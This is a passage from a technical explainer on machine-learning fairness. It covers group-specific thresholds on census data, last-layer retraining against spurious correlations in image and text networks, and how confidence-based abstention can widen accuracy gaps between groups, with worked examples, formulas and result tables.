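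The European Union has no comparable rule about cut-offs, but its equality directives restrict them. Directive 2000/43 prohibits treating someone less favourably because of racial or ethnic origin in employment and in access to publicly available goods and services. Directive 2004/113 does the same for sex in goods and services. Both allow member states to adopt measures that compensate for disadvantage, so a separate cut-off for one group would generally have to rest on such a measure. The Court of Justice has limited such measures in employment, rejecting in *Abrahamsson* (2000) a Swedish rule that gave university posts to sufficiently qualified candidates of the under-represented sex ahead of better-qualified competitors.

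## Group thresholds on census data and image networks: when the trained scores are good enough

In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained 11,000 models on six datasets to see whether failures like Woodworth and colleagues' counterexamples occur in real tabular data. They found no such failures.

Five of the six datasets come from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, with 0.6 to 2.3 million rows each. The tasks are to predict income, commuting time, health insurance coverage, a change of address and employment. The sixth is MEPS, the medical survey that Hansen and colleagues also used. Cruz and Hardt compared error rates between four racial groups on the census tasks and three on MEPS.

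The researchers used four standard learners: random forests, neural networks, logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. They combined these with five fairness methods. Two change the data before training, for example by removing the correlation between race and the other features. The other three change the training, either by adding a fairness constraint or by training repeatedly on reweighted data. Some methods work only with certain learners, which left 20 combinations, counting the four learners on their own. The researchers trained 50 models per combination with different settings, or 1,000 per dataset. They then repeated the census tasks with only Black and white people.

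### Removing a model's fairness constraint

Two problems had distorted earlier comparisons between thresholds and fairness training. Researchers usually set thresholds to equalize error rates exactly across groups, while fairness training usually leaves a gap and so loses less accuracy. The methods also started from models of different quality, so a method could look better only because its underlying model was better.

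Cruz and Hardt solve the second problem with a step they call unprocessing. Suppose a standard model is 82% accurate and its error rates differ by 0.30 between groups, while a fairness-trained model is 79% accurate with a gap of 0.05, so neither is better on both measures. To unprocess the fairness-trained model, the analyst keeps its scores but chooses new group thresholds that maximize accuracy and ignore fairness. If its accuracy rises only to 81%, the standard model probably has the better scores, and thresholds that reduce the standard model's gap to 0.05 should leave it more than 79% accurate.

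Unprocessing hardly changes a standard model, because training tends to calibrate its scores within each group. If a false positive costs $k_{FP}$ and a false negative $k_{FN}$, flagging a case with a calibrated score of $p$ has an expected cost of $(1-p)k_{FP}$, and not flagging it costs $p\,k_{FN}$. The two are equal at

$$t=\frac{k_{FP}}{k_{FP}+k_{FN}}$$

so the best threshold is the same in every group, and it is 0.5 if both mistakes cost the same.

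Fairness-trained models changed much more. On the income data, unprocessing brought their accuracy and error gaps into the same range as those of the standard models. This suggests that fairness training had mostly shifted the groups' scores relative to the threshold, which an operator can also do after training.

### Thresholds for approximate equality

To solve the first problem, Cruz and Hardt needed the best thresholds for any permitted gap $r$. Let $x_s$ and $y_s$ be the false and true positive rates of group $s$, and let $n_s^-$ and $n_s^+$ be the shares of all cases that are negative and positive members of the group. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the task is to minimize the error rate

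$$\sum_s \left[\,n_s^-x_s+n_s^+(1-y_s)\,\right]$$

subject to $|x_a-x_b|\le r$ and $|y_a-y_b|\le r$ for every pair of groups. Each pair $(x_s,y_s)$ must also be one that the group can reach with cut-offs and lotteries between them. These reachable pairs form a polygon, so all the conditions are linear, and a standard solver usually needs only a few seconds.

Setting $r=0$ gives exact equalized odds, which may require a lottery. Allowing a small gap can make the lottery unnecessary. In the earlier lending example, a cut-off of 600 approved 90% of group A's repayers, 60% of group B's repayers and 20% of defaulters in each group. With $r=0.3$, the lender could use this cut-off for everyone.

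### One accurate model against a thousand

For each dataset, Cruz and Hardt unprocessed all 1,000 models and picked the most accurate one on validation data, without regard to fairness. They then computed its thresholds for a series of permitted gaps, in steps of 0.01, and compared the adjusted model with all 1,000 original models on separate test data. In every case, it matched or beat the original models in accuracy at the same gap, within 95% confidence intervals.

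On the census tasks with four groups, the most accurate model always used boosted trees. For income and insurance, it was a standard model. For commuting and employment, Cruz and Hardt had removed correlations with race from the data before training it, and for changes of address they had used a fairness method called grid search. They conclude that these methods produced more accurate scores in those cases, though with 1,000 candidate models, small differences in accuracy can also arise by chance. The practical advice is to choose the most accurate scores, whatever method produced them, and then set the thresholds.

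Hardt and colleagues' theorem probably explains this. It guarantees good results from thresholds when the scores are close to the true probabilities given the features. Boosted trees probably come close on these tables, since they can learn from hundreds of thousands of cases. Even with such scores, predictions may be inaccurate. The best model for commuting time was only 71.3% accurate, but a score near 0.5 is correct if the features reveal little about a person's commute.

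Some of the 11 comparisons were weak tests. MEPS has only about 49,000 rows, and its confidence intervals were so wide that a real advantage for another method could have gone unnoticed. When the researchers compared only Black and white people, the best models for employment and changes of address had gaps below 0.01 before any adjustment, so there was almost nothing to correct.

The thresholds also require each person's group at the time of the decision, while some kinds of fairness training need it only during training.

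### Later tests on tables

Some organizations train models on synthetic tables, which imitate real records while limiting what they reveal about real people. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) compared several adjustments on models trained with such data. Equalized-odds adjustment and reject-option classification, which changes decisions near the threshold in favour of the disadvantaged group, both repeatedly reduced the differences between groups with a limited loss of performance. Calibrated equalized odds, Pleiss and colleagues' method for equalizing a single error measure, was less reliable, and its results depended more on the dataset and the fairness measure.

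*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) found that optimized thresholds lowered accuracy in the worst-off subgroup much more often than random differences between training runs would explain. No other method did this. The median drop was about 12 percentage points, compared with 2 for the other methods. Part of this drop arose because the optimizer maximized balanced accuracy, which gives both labels equal weight, while the other methods used their default thresholds. The median drop in balanced accuracy was smaller, at about 6 points.

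This doesn't contradict Cruz and Hardt, who measured overall accuracy and the gap between groups. A classifier can narrow the gap by becoming worse for the groups it served well, as with the lottery in the credit example. An operator who wants to help the worst-off group has to measure that group's accuracy directly.

### Photographs with misleading backgrounds

Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text. In Waterbirds, a common test for image networks, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds in bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. In the training data, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show the rarest combination of bird and background. A network can therefore get high average accuracy by relying on the background. In CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair, the misleading attribute is gender, since blond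 men make up only 1% of the images.

Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, asked where in the network this bias arises. An image network turns a picture into a list of numbers called features, and its last layer computes the logits as weighted sums of those features. The researchers found that the logits of rare groups were shifted by a consistent amount, and they tried two corrections. One uses validation data to set a separate threshold for each value of the misleading attribute, such as each background. The other keeps the features fixed and fits a new last layer. They reported that these corrections were competitive with changes to the training.

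A simple example shows how thresholds can correct the bias. Suppose the logit for "waterbird" goes up by 2 if the bird is a waterbird and down by 2 if it is not, and also goes up by 3 if the background is water and down by 3 if it is land.

| | From the bird | From the background | Logit | Common threshold of 0 | Threshold of 3 on water, −3 on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 2 | 3 | 5 | Right | Right |
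| Waterbird on land | 2 | −3 | −1 | Wrong | Right |
| Landbird on water | −2 | 3 | 1 | Wrong | Right |
| Landbird on land | −2 | −3 | −5 | Right | Right |

No single threshold classifies all four birds correctly, because the landbird on water has a higher logit than the waterbird on land. A separate threshold for each background removes the background's effect on the classification.

Real networks behave somewhat like this. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, gave a trained network the bird alone, the background alone and the whole picture. The sum of the logits for the bird and the background was a good approximation of the logit for the whole picture.

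Separate thresholds stop working when backgrounds of the same kind have different effects. Suppose a landbird contributes −2 to the logit and a waterbird 2, while open sea adds 5 and a muddy pond adds only 1. A landbird over the sea gets −2 + 5 = 3, and a waterbird on the pond gets 2 + 1 = 3. Both pictures have a water background and the same score, so no adjustment based on the score and the group can separate them. The network's features may still distinguish the birds, because only the last layer adds the evidence from the bird and the background together. A new last layer that gives the background no weight would give the landbird −2 and the waterbird 2.

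Menon and colleagues also found that larger networks could do better on rare groups after correction, although earlier work had attributed poor results on such groups to excess size. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, found that increasing model size did not hurt performance on the worst group, even under standard training, and sometimes improved it.

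### What the features still contain

Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether networks that rely on the background have also learned to recognize the birds. They trained networks on several versions of Waterbirds and then replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. The table gives the accuracy on the worst group:

| Training images | Test images with backgrounds | Test images on grey |
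|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The third network was trained without any birds on the wrong background, and it misclassified most of the worst group when backgrounds were present. When the backgrounds were replaced with grey, it did about as well as the network trained on balanced data. It had learned to recognize the birds, but the background often outweighed the bird in the final score.

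The researchers then replaced only the last layer, a method they call deep feature reweighting. It has four steps:

1. Train the network in the standard way on the unbalanced data.
2. Run it on held-out images with group labels, and save the features of each image.
3. Draw a subset with the same number of images from each group, and fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the features. A penalty on the weights lets it drop features it doesn't need.
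4. Repeat this with ten random subsets and average the weights.

On Waterbirds, each fit selects from 2,048 features using only about 500 images. Without the careful choice of penalty, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7%.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested two text datasets. In MultiNLI, the model judges whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and words such as "no" and "never" are misleading clues to contradiction. On Civil Comments, they took the worst result across 16 overlapping groups of toxic and benign comments that mention particular identities.

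| Dataset | Worst group: standard training | Worst group: new last layer | Worst group: group DRO | Average: standard training | Average: new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Civil Comments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

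On the image datasets, training a new last layer removed most of the worst group's errors and did about as well as training the whole network with group DRO. Average accuracy fell by about four percentage points, because the averages weight each group by its share of the training data, where background and gender are useful clues. The improvement on text was smaller, but group DRO did not do much better there, so the last layer was probably not the main source of the remaining errors.

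*Understanding Post-Hoc Adaptation for Improving Subgroup Robustness* helps explain why the two methods perform so similarly. It compared networks trained with several methods meant to protect rare groups and found that the networks had learned practically identical features.

### When the features are not good enough

A new last layer can only reweight features that the network already computes. The networks in the table were pretrained on large general collections of images or text. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network from scratch on the 4,795 Waterbirds images, its worst-group accuracy was 6.9%, and a new last layer raised it only to 53.9%. On CelebA, which has far more images, a network trained from scratch still reached 85.0%.

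A perfect correlation during training can also weaken the useful features. In another test, a small network had to recognize handwritten digits whose colours were misleading clues. When the colour matched the digit's class in 95% of the training images, a new last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 40.8% to 91.6%. When it matched in all of them, accuracy on the worst group rose from 0% to 77.3%. A network trained without the correlation reached 94.5%.

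Fitting a new last layer can't fully correct some biases because they are too deeply built into the network's features. When a picture has the shape of one object and the texture of another, networks trained on ImageNet mostly classify it by texture. A standard network classified by shape in 21.4% of such decisions. Fitting a new last layer on images without reliable textures raised this to 34.0%, but training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

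### Where adjustment ends and retraining begins

Unlike setting a group threshold, replacing the last layer is a small form of retraining. For a ResNet-50 with two classes, it means fitting 2,048 weights and an intercept while the network's millions of other parameters stay fixed. A hospital that receives only a vendor's scores can set its own thresholds but cannot fit a new last layer.

Retraining more of the network doesn't necessarily help. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained every layer from scratch on the small balanced set, worst-group accuracy was 35.6% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA. The small set is enough to choose weights for existing features, but not to learn good ones.

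*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) describes an intermediate option that changes how a fixed network processes each image, without new weights or group labels. This method raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8% on Waterbirds and from 43.4% to 53.8% on CelebA. The CelebA gain is about a quarter of what Kirichenko and colleagues achieved with a new last layer. The method still needs access to the network's internals, but it may be useful when group labels are unavailable.

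### The data these repairs need

The examples used to fit the last layer should be new to the network. When Kirichenko and colleagues reused training data, worst-group accuracy was 80.7% on CelebA and 58.0% on Civil Comments, compared with 88.3% and 70.1% on held-out data. They explain that a network's features for rare examples it has trained on differ from its features for new examples of the same kind, so weights fitted to the training examples work less well on new ones.

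To check this, they removed the rare groups from the first stage of training and used them only to fit the last layer. Before that step, the CelebA network classified 21.7% of its worst group correctly and the Civil Comments model 8.4%. Refitting the last layer raised these accuracies to 89.0% and 66.5%, higher than those of the models that had used the rare examples in both stages. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen, 2022) also uses separate data for the two stages.

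The held-out data must also be better balanced than the training data. In 2023, researchers reported that a new last layer helps rare groups even when fitted to data as unbalanced as the training set, a result they called a "free lunch". Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, traced most of the effect to hidden differences in balance. They varied the size of the rare groups from 5% to 100% of the common ones, separately for the training and held-out data, keeping the total amount of data constant. A new last layer clearly improved on standard training only if the held-out data were better balanced, and it did worse if they were less balanced.

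The earlier success on Waterbirds came from fitting the last layer to part of the validation set, which is better balanced than the training set. On CelebA and Civil Comments, the researchers had compared this approach with networks whose training method had itself lowered worst-group accuracy.

Another method, automatic feature reweighting, balances the groups indirectly and needs no group labels to fit the last layer. It weights each held-out example in a class in proportion to $\exp(-\gamma p)$, where $p$ is the standard network's score for the correct label. With $\gamma=4$, an example with $p=0.1$ counts 30 times as much as one with $p=0.95$. Rare groups gain weight because the network makes most of its mistakes on them.

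Even when labels are available, the operator has to choose the right groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that some choices of groups gave worse results than no correction. Sometimes the best way to reduce a disparity between one set of groups was to use a different set for the correction. A difference in error rates between groups is therefore not enough reason to base the correction on those groups.

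Even a successful repair leaves the misleading information in the network. *BiasFlow* (2026) fitted simple linear classifiers to the features of standard networks trained on CelebA, and these identified gender with about 90–93% accuracy. Retraining the last layer can only give that information less weight. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that, on medical data, this method can improve accuracy for the worst group, but the repaired model remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

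## Abstention on photographs, x-rays and text: when refusing more cases widens the gap

An operator who cannot correct a network's errors on a rare group can still have the network abstain when its confidence is low. This helps the group only if the network is less confident in its wrong answers about the group's members than in its right ones. Jones and colleagues tested this on five datasets in which a misleading feature predicts the label. As the networks answered fewer cases, average accuracy rose on all five, but accuracy on the worst group rose slowly on one, went up and down on three and fell on the fifth.

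### Five datasets and their worst groups

The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on photographs, a DenseNet-121 on x-rays and BERT, a language model, on text, all in the standard way (ERM). They formed one group for each combination of label and misleading feature, and used these groups only to evaluate the results.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading feature | Worst group | Its accuracy as coverage falls |
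|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Recognize blond hair | Gender | Blond men | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Tell waterbirds from landbirds | Background | Waterbirds on land | Rises, then falls |
| CheXpert-device | Find fluid around the lung | Support device, such as a chest tube | Fluid but no device | Rises, then falls |
| Civil Comments | Recognize toxic comments | Mention of Christianity | Toxic comments that mention it | Rises and falls |
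| MultiNLI | Judge how two sentences are related | Words such as "no" and "never" | Neutral pairs with such words | Rises slowly |

In the first four datasets, the worst group makes up between 0.9% and 4.9% of the training examples. On Civil Comments, the model tends to miss toxic comments that mention Christianity, because comments that mention it are less often toxic. This error is the reverse of the false alarm about the Clintons.

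On CelebA, the network classified fewer than half of the blond men correctly before abstaining, and its accuracy on those it still classified fell as it abstained more. The more confident it was about a blond man's hair colour, the more likely it was to be wrong. On Waterbirds, CheXpert-device and Civil Comments, accuracy on the worst group improved by at most 10 percentage points before so few cases remained that the estimates became noisy, according to the researchers' post on the Stanford AI Lab blog.

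MultiNLI had the best result, but even there the gap between the two worst groups widened from 12 to 20 percentage points. When the model answered half of all cases instead of all of them, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% on the worst group and from 77% to 95% on the second-worst. The error rate fell by less than a third in the worst group and by more than three quarters in the second-worst.

### Fluid around the lung, but no chest tube

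Doctors often treat pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung, by inserting a tube into the chest to drain it. Many x-rays that show the fluid therefore also show a tube, and a network can score well in training by detecting the tube. Jones and colleagues strengthened this correlation by selecting training images so that 90% showed either both fluid and a support device or neither.

A network that relies on the tube tends to miss patients who have fluid but no tube. A correct answer matters most for these patients, because they may be untreated and even undiagnosed. Abstention is meant to pass uncertain images to a doctor, but if the missing tube makes the network confident that there is no fluid, it doesn't abstain, and no doctor sees the image. Even when the network does abstain, *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that deferring to people is "far from a neutral fix".

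### The margin

To explain these results, Jones and colleagues combine confidence and correctness into one number, the margin. For two labels they define confidence as

$$\hat c=\frac12\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the score of the predicted label. A score of 0.5 gives a confidence of 0, and 0.88 gives a confidence of 1. The margin is $\hat c$ if the prediction is right and $-\hat c$ if it is wrong. A confident error therefore has a large negative margin.

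At a threshold $\tau$, the system gives a right answer if the margin is at least $\tau$ and a wrong one if it is at most $-\tau$. It abstains in between. If $F(t)$ is the share of cases with a margin of at most $t$, selective accuracy is

$$A_F(\tau)=\frac{1-F(\tau)}{1-F(\tau)+F(-\tau)}$$

Suppose the margins in one group follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. Without abstention, 84% of the answers are right. At $\tau=1$, the right answers make up 50% of all cases and the wrong ones 2.3%, so accuracy rises to 0.50/0.523, or 96%.

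In another group, the margins have the same variance but a mean of −0.25, so the classifier is right on 40% of cases before it abstains on any. At $\tau=1$, it answers 10.6% of the group's cases correctly and 22.7% incorrectly, so accuracy on the cases it still answers falls to 32%. The threshold removes 74% of this group's right answers but only 62% of its wrong ones.

### When accuracy has to rise or fall

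The first few refusals already show whether a group's accuracy rises or falls. These cases have margins close to zero, and if the margin's density $f$ is continuous there, about half of them would have been right. If the system refuses 50 right and 50 wrong answers out of 1,000 cases from each group in the example, accuracy in the better group rises from 84% to 88%, because that group had few wrong answers to begin with. In the other group it falls from 40% to 39%.

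At higher thresholds, accuracy keeps rising as long as each increase removes a larger share of the remaining wrong answers than of the remaining right ones:

$$\frac{f(-\tau)}{F(-\tau)}\ge\frac{f(\tau)}{1-F(\tau)}$$

Jones and colleagues prove that if a distribution is symmetric and the logarithm of $F$ is concave below the mean (a property they call left-log-concavity), then $A_F(\tau)$ rises steadily with $\tau$ when $A_F(0)\ge 1/2$ and falls steadily otherwise. Normal and uniform distributions meet these conditions, as does an equal mixture of two normal distributions with the same variance. A classifier's overall accuracy can therefore start above 50% and rise steadily with $\tau$ while its accuracy on the worst group starts below 50% and falls steadily.

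A second proposition covers some skewed distributions, with densities of the form

$$f_{\alpha,\mu}(t)=2h(t-\mu)\,G(\alpha(t-\mu))$$

Here $h$ is a density symmetric about zero, $G$ is the cumulative distribution function of another symmetric distribution, and $\alpha$ sets the skew. If accuracy rises steadily without skew ($\alpha=0$), it also rises steadily with any skew to the right ($\alpha>0$), which adds confident right answers. If accuracy falls steadily without skew, it also falls with any skew to the left.

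A test from November 2026 fits this account. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, studied two versions of CLIP and a similar model called SigLIP. These models classify an image by comparing it with written descriptions, and the researchers did not train them on Waterbirds. They used the names of 200 bird species as descriptions in one experiment, and only the words "waterbird" and "landbird" in another. The table shows the highest error rate of any group:

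| Model | Descriptions | About 90% coverage | About 80% | About 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | Species | 30.6% | 28.1% | 24.0% |
| LAION CLIP | Species | 30.0% | 25.7% | 21.4% |
| SigLIP | Species | 6.7% | 5.3% | 3.5% |
| OpenAI CLIP | Two words | 57.2% | 58.9% | 60.8% |
| LAION CLIP | Two words | 73.0% | 76.7% | 78.6% |
| SigLIP | Two words | 51.2% | 52.3% | 52.7% |

The same three models, tested on the same photographs, had worst error rates below 50% with species names and above 50% with the two-word descriptions. As the models abstained more, these rates fell with species names but rose with the two-word descriptions, so the effect of abstaining depended on how well the descriptions worked.

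### Curves that the theory does not cover

The propositions don't explain why accuracy on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device first rose and then fell. In both datasets the network classified more than half of the worst group correctly, but the group's margins were left-skewed (−0.30 and −0.33), and the proposition about skew covers rising accuracy only for right-skewed margins. The theory also doesn't cover the mixed curve on Civil Comments, because it describes only steady movement in one direction.

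A small example shows how a left skew can produce such a curve:

| Confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 | 15 |
| Medium | 45 | 5 |
| High | 5 | 15 |

The system gets 65 of these 100 cases right. Refusing the low-confidence cases raises accuracy to 50 out of 70, or 71%. If the system also refuses the medium-confidence cases, accuracy falls to 5 out of 20, or 25%. An operator who tested only the lower threshold would conclude that abstention helps this group.

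Jones and colleagues leave open which data and training methods produce which margin distributions. For two labels, part of the answer follows from the definition of the margin, which is half the logit if the true label is positive and minus half the logit if it is negative. If training has lowered the logits of all x-rays without a device by the same amount, the margin distribution of patients with fluid but no device shifts left by half that amount.

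### Comparing abstention with a group-blind lottery

Abstention can raise a group's accuracy and still widen the gap between it and a better-performing group. Suppose the weaker group in the example had a mean margin of 0.25 instead of −0.25. At $\tau=1$ its accuracy would rise from 60% to 68%, but the better group's would still rise from 84% to 96%, so the gap would grow from 24 to 27 points.

Jones and colleagues compare such results with a group-agnostic reference. At each threshold, the reference keeps as many right and wrong answers as the real system, but draws them at random from the right and wrong answers the classifier would give without abstaining. The share of right answers kept is therefore the same in every group, as is the share of wrong answers kept, so the reference satisfies equalized odds for the decision whether to answer.

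Return to the means of 1 and −0.25, with 9,000 cases in the better group and 1,000 in the other:

| | Large group | Small group | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 7,572 of 9,000 right (84%) | 401 of 1,000 (40%) | 7,973 of 10,000 (80%) |
| Threshold of 1 | 4,500 of 4,705 (96%) | 106 of 332 (32%) | 4,606 of 5,037 (91%) |
| Group-agnostic reference | 4,374 of 4,678 (94%) | 232 of 359 (65%) | 4,606 of 5,037 (91%) |

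Overall, the threshold keeps 58% of the right answers and 21% of the wrong ones. If it kept the same shares in each group, accuracy in the small group would rise to 65%, a much larger gain than in the large group, because a larger share of the small group's answers are wrong. The real threshold instead lowers the small group's accuracy to 32%, although overall accuracy is the same in both cases.

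Nobody can use the reference as a working system, because it requires knowing which answers are right. The same is true of the Robin Hood reference, which keeps the same totals of right and wrong answers but selects them to make the groups' accuracies as equal as possible. In the example, it could bring both groups to 91%.

In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the networks did substantially worse than the group-agnostic reference on the worst group. Sahoo and colleagues found a worst-group error rate clearly above this reference in five of their six combinations of model and descriptions. For OpenAI's CLIP with species names, the rate was 28.1%, compared with 22.7% for the reference. Abstention helped this group, but less than a method that treated the groups equally would have.

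### Why a large initial gap is hard to close

Jones and colleagues also derive a condition that the system must meet to match or beat the reference on the worst group at every threshold. Let $f_{wg}$ and $A_{wg}$ be the density of the margins and the accuracy in the worst group, and $f_{o}$ and $A_{o}$ the same for all other cases. If both accuracies are above 50%, the condition is

$$\frac{f_{o}(0)}{f_{wg}(0)}\le\frac{1-A_{o}(0)}{1-A_{wg}(0)}$$

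In other words, the first refusals must remove at least as large a share of the worst group's errors as of everyone else's. If accuracy is 60% in the worst group and 80% elsewhere, cases with a margin near zero must be at least twice as common in the worst group. The required ratio rises with accuracy elsewhere, and if that is 95%, such cases must be at least eight times as common.

If the two margin distributions have the same log-concave shape and differ only in position, the worst group does no better than the reference at any threshold. A distribution is log-concave if the logarithm of its density is concave, as with the normal distribution. The margins on CheXpert-device came close to this pattern, which a constant offset would also produce. Separate thresholds for x-rays with and without a device could undo such an offset, but a single confidence threshold cannot.

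If the distributions also differ in width, the system can match the reference throughout only if the worst group's distribution is narrower, but on Waterbirds it was wider. In the paper's simulations of pairs of normal distributions with many different means and variances, abstention did worse than the reference for most pairs.

### Changing the confidence measure

An operator might try a better measure of confidence before retraining the network. Jones and colleagues tried Monte Carlo dropout, running the network ten times with random parts of it switched off each time. Confidence is high if the score of the predicted label hardly changes between runs. The results were similar to those for ordinary confidence but slightly worse on average, and accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds fell more sharply.

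Sahoo and colleagues had more success on Waterbirds with the maximum logit. For two classes, ordinary confidence depends only on the difference between their logits. The maximum logit is the winning class's own logit, which measures how well the image matches that class's description, regardless of how well it matches the other. At a target coverage of 80% with species names, using the maximum logit reduced the gap between overall coverage and the least-covered group's coverage from 13–22 percentage points to 4–6.

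An experiment with artificial backgrounds suggests why. The researchers pasted the same bird in the same position onto different backgrounds. With species names, switching between land and water changed the difference between the two logits 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as switching between two backgrounds of the same type. Their average depended much less on the type of background.

More even coverage did not make the answers more reliable. Overall error on Waterbirds rose by 1.5 to 2.3 points, and the worst group's error rate showed no clear change in any of the three models. On NICO++, a dataset of 60 kinds of objects in six contexts, the maximum logit raised the error rate in the worst context by 5.4 to 6.6 points. For OpenAI's CLIP, adding random noise to ordinary confidence gave at least as good a combination of even coverage and low error as the maximum logit did. An operator would have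 to test a new confidence measure on each task, using cases whose groups are known.

### Closing the gap before abstaining

If abstention mostly magnifies an existing gap, training should reduce the gap first. Jones and colleagues retrained their networks with group DRO, and worst-group accuracy then rose on all five datasets as coverage fell. It rose about as fast as the group-agnostic reference, with small shortfalls on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device.

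Group DRO doesn't take abstention into account, but in these experiments it brought the groups' accuracies closer together and also made their margin distributions much more alike, so the same threshold had similar effects on all of them. Equal accuracies alone would not guarantee this, because two groups can both be 80% accurate while the classifier's errors are low-confidence in one and high-confidence in the other.

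Some groups still behaved differently. In two MultiNLI groups, accuracy dropped when the model answered only about 20% of all cases, including less than 1% of the cases in these groups. The researchers found wrong labels on 17 of the 20 examples from these groups on which the model was most confident, so many of the apparent errors were probably correct answers. Two Civil Comments groups improved only slowly, but their curves looked like those of the other groups when the researchers removed comments on which the raters were closely divided.

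Group DRO has not worked everywhere. In Surana's toxicity tests, a group DRO model's error rate rose as it refused more comments. In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested group DRO on chest x-rays with many diagnoses, some of them rare. They studied ordinary thresholds rather than abstention, and found that with group DRO alone, the classifier still missed rare findings in some groups of patients.

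Group DRO also requires someone to choose the relevant groups in advance and label every training example with its group. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) adds that the validation examples need group labels too, and that these labels are often unavailable. For x-rays, this means recording whether each image shows a support device. The trained network doesn't need this information for new patients.

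### Training for sufficiency

Another approach is to train the network so that its confidence has the same meaning in every group. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency*, require the network's features $\Phi(x)$ to contain everything that the group could reveal about the label. For two groups $a$ and $b$, the condition, called sufficiency, is

$$P(Y=1\mid\Phi(x),D=a)=P(Y=1\mid\Phi(x),D=b)$$

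where $D$ is the group. From such features one can compute scores that are calibrated within each group. Abstention then raises accuracy in every group, because refusing the least confident answers removes the least accurate ones. The same argument applies to precision, the share of positive predictions that are right.

To enforce the condition, Lee and colleagues train a separate small classifier for each group on top of the shared features. They then add a penalty to the training loss:

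$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log q(y_i\mid\Phi(x_i);\theta_{d_i})-\log q(y_i\mid\Phi(x_i);\theta_{\tilde d_i})\right]$$

Here $q(\cdot\,;\theta_{d_i})$ is the classifier for the example's own group, and $\theta_{\tilde d_i}$ parameterizes the classifier for a group drawn at random. If a group's own classifier predicts its labels better than the others do, the features relate to the labels differently across groups and the penalty is high. Training changes the features until it hardly matters which group's classifier makes the prediction. A joint classifier then makes the final predictions without using the group.

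The researchers compared this method with standard training and group DRO. Both measures in the table combine results from all coverage levels. The precision gap is the area between the two groups' precision curves.

| Dataset | Accuracy: standard | Group DRO | Sufficiency | Precision gap: standard | Group DRO | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.931 | 0.911 | 0.887 | 0.220 | 0.116 | 0.021 |
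| CelebA | 0.852 | 0.965 | 0.975 | 0.094 | 0.018 | 0.013 |
| Civil Comments | 0.888 | 0.944 | 0.943 | 0.026 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| CheXpert-device | 0.929 | 0.933 | 0.934 | 0.064 | 0.080 | 0.031 |

Sufficiency training had the smallest precision gap on all four datasets. The gap shrank most on the Adult census data, but accuracy also fell. The researchers had made that dataset unusually biased by deleting all but 50 high earners of one sex. On CelebA and Civil Comments, sufficiency training had only a small advantage over group DRO.

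Lee and colleagues found that group DRO widened the precision gap on CheXpert-device, although Jones and colleagues had found that it helped there, but the two studies measure different things. Lee and colleagues divide the x-rays only by whether they show a device, and look at positive predictions. Their worst errors are false alarms about patients who have a device but no fluid. Jones and colleagues' worst group is patients with fluid but no device, whom the network misses.

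This difference also limits the theorem, which guarantees rising accuracy for men but not for blond men. Suppose a classifier gives 950 men a score of 0.02 for blond hair, and 19 of them are blond. It gives another 50 men a score of 0.6, and 30 of them are blond. These scores are perfectly calibrated for men.

| | All cases answered | Confidence of at least 0.9 required |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 961 of 1,000 right (96%) | 931 of 950 (98%) |
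| Blond men | 30 of 49 right (61%) | 0 of 19 (0%) |

The system abstains on all 50 men with a score of 0.6, including every blond man it had classified correctly. The classifier treats the remaining blond men like men with dark hair. Calibrating the scores cannot prevent this, because a blond person who resembles people who usually aren't blond will get a low score.

### Predicting amounts

Abstention can cause the same problem when a model predicts an amount, such as a patient's medical costs. Shah, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*, propose a requirement called monotonic selective risk. The system makes a prediction $f(X)$ only if its estimated uncertainty $g(X)$ is at most $\tau$, and for every group $d$ and any $\tau<\tau'$ the average squared error must satisfy

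$$E[(Y-f(X))^2\mid g(X)\le\tau,D=d]\le E[(Y-f(X))^2\mid g(X)\le\tau',D=d]$$

Stricter thresholds may therefore never increase any group's error.

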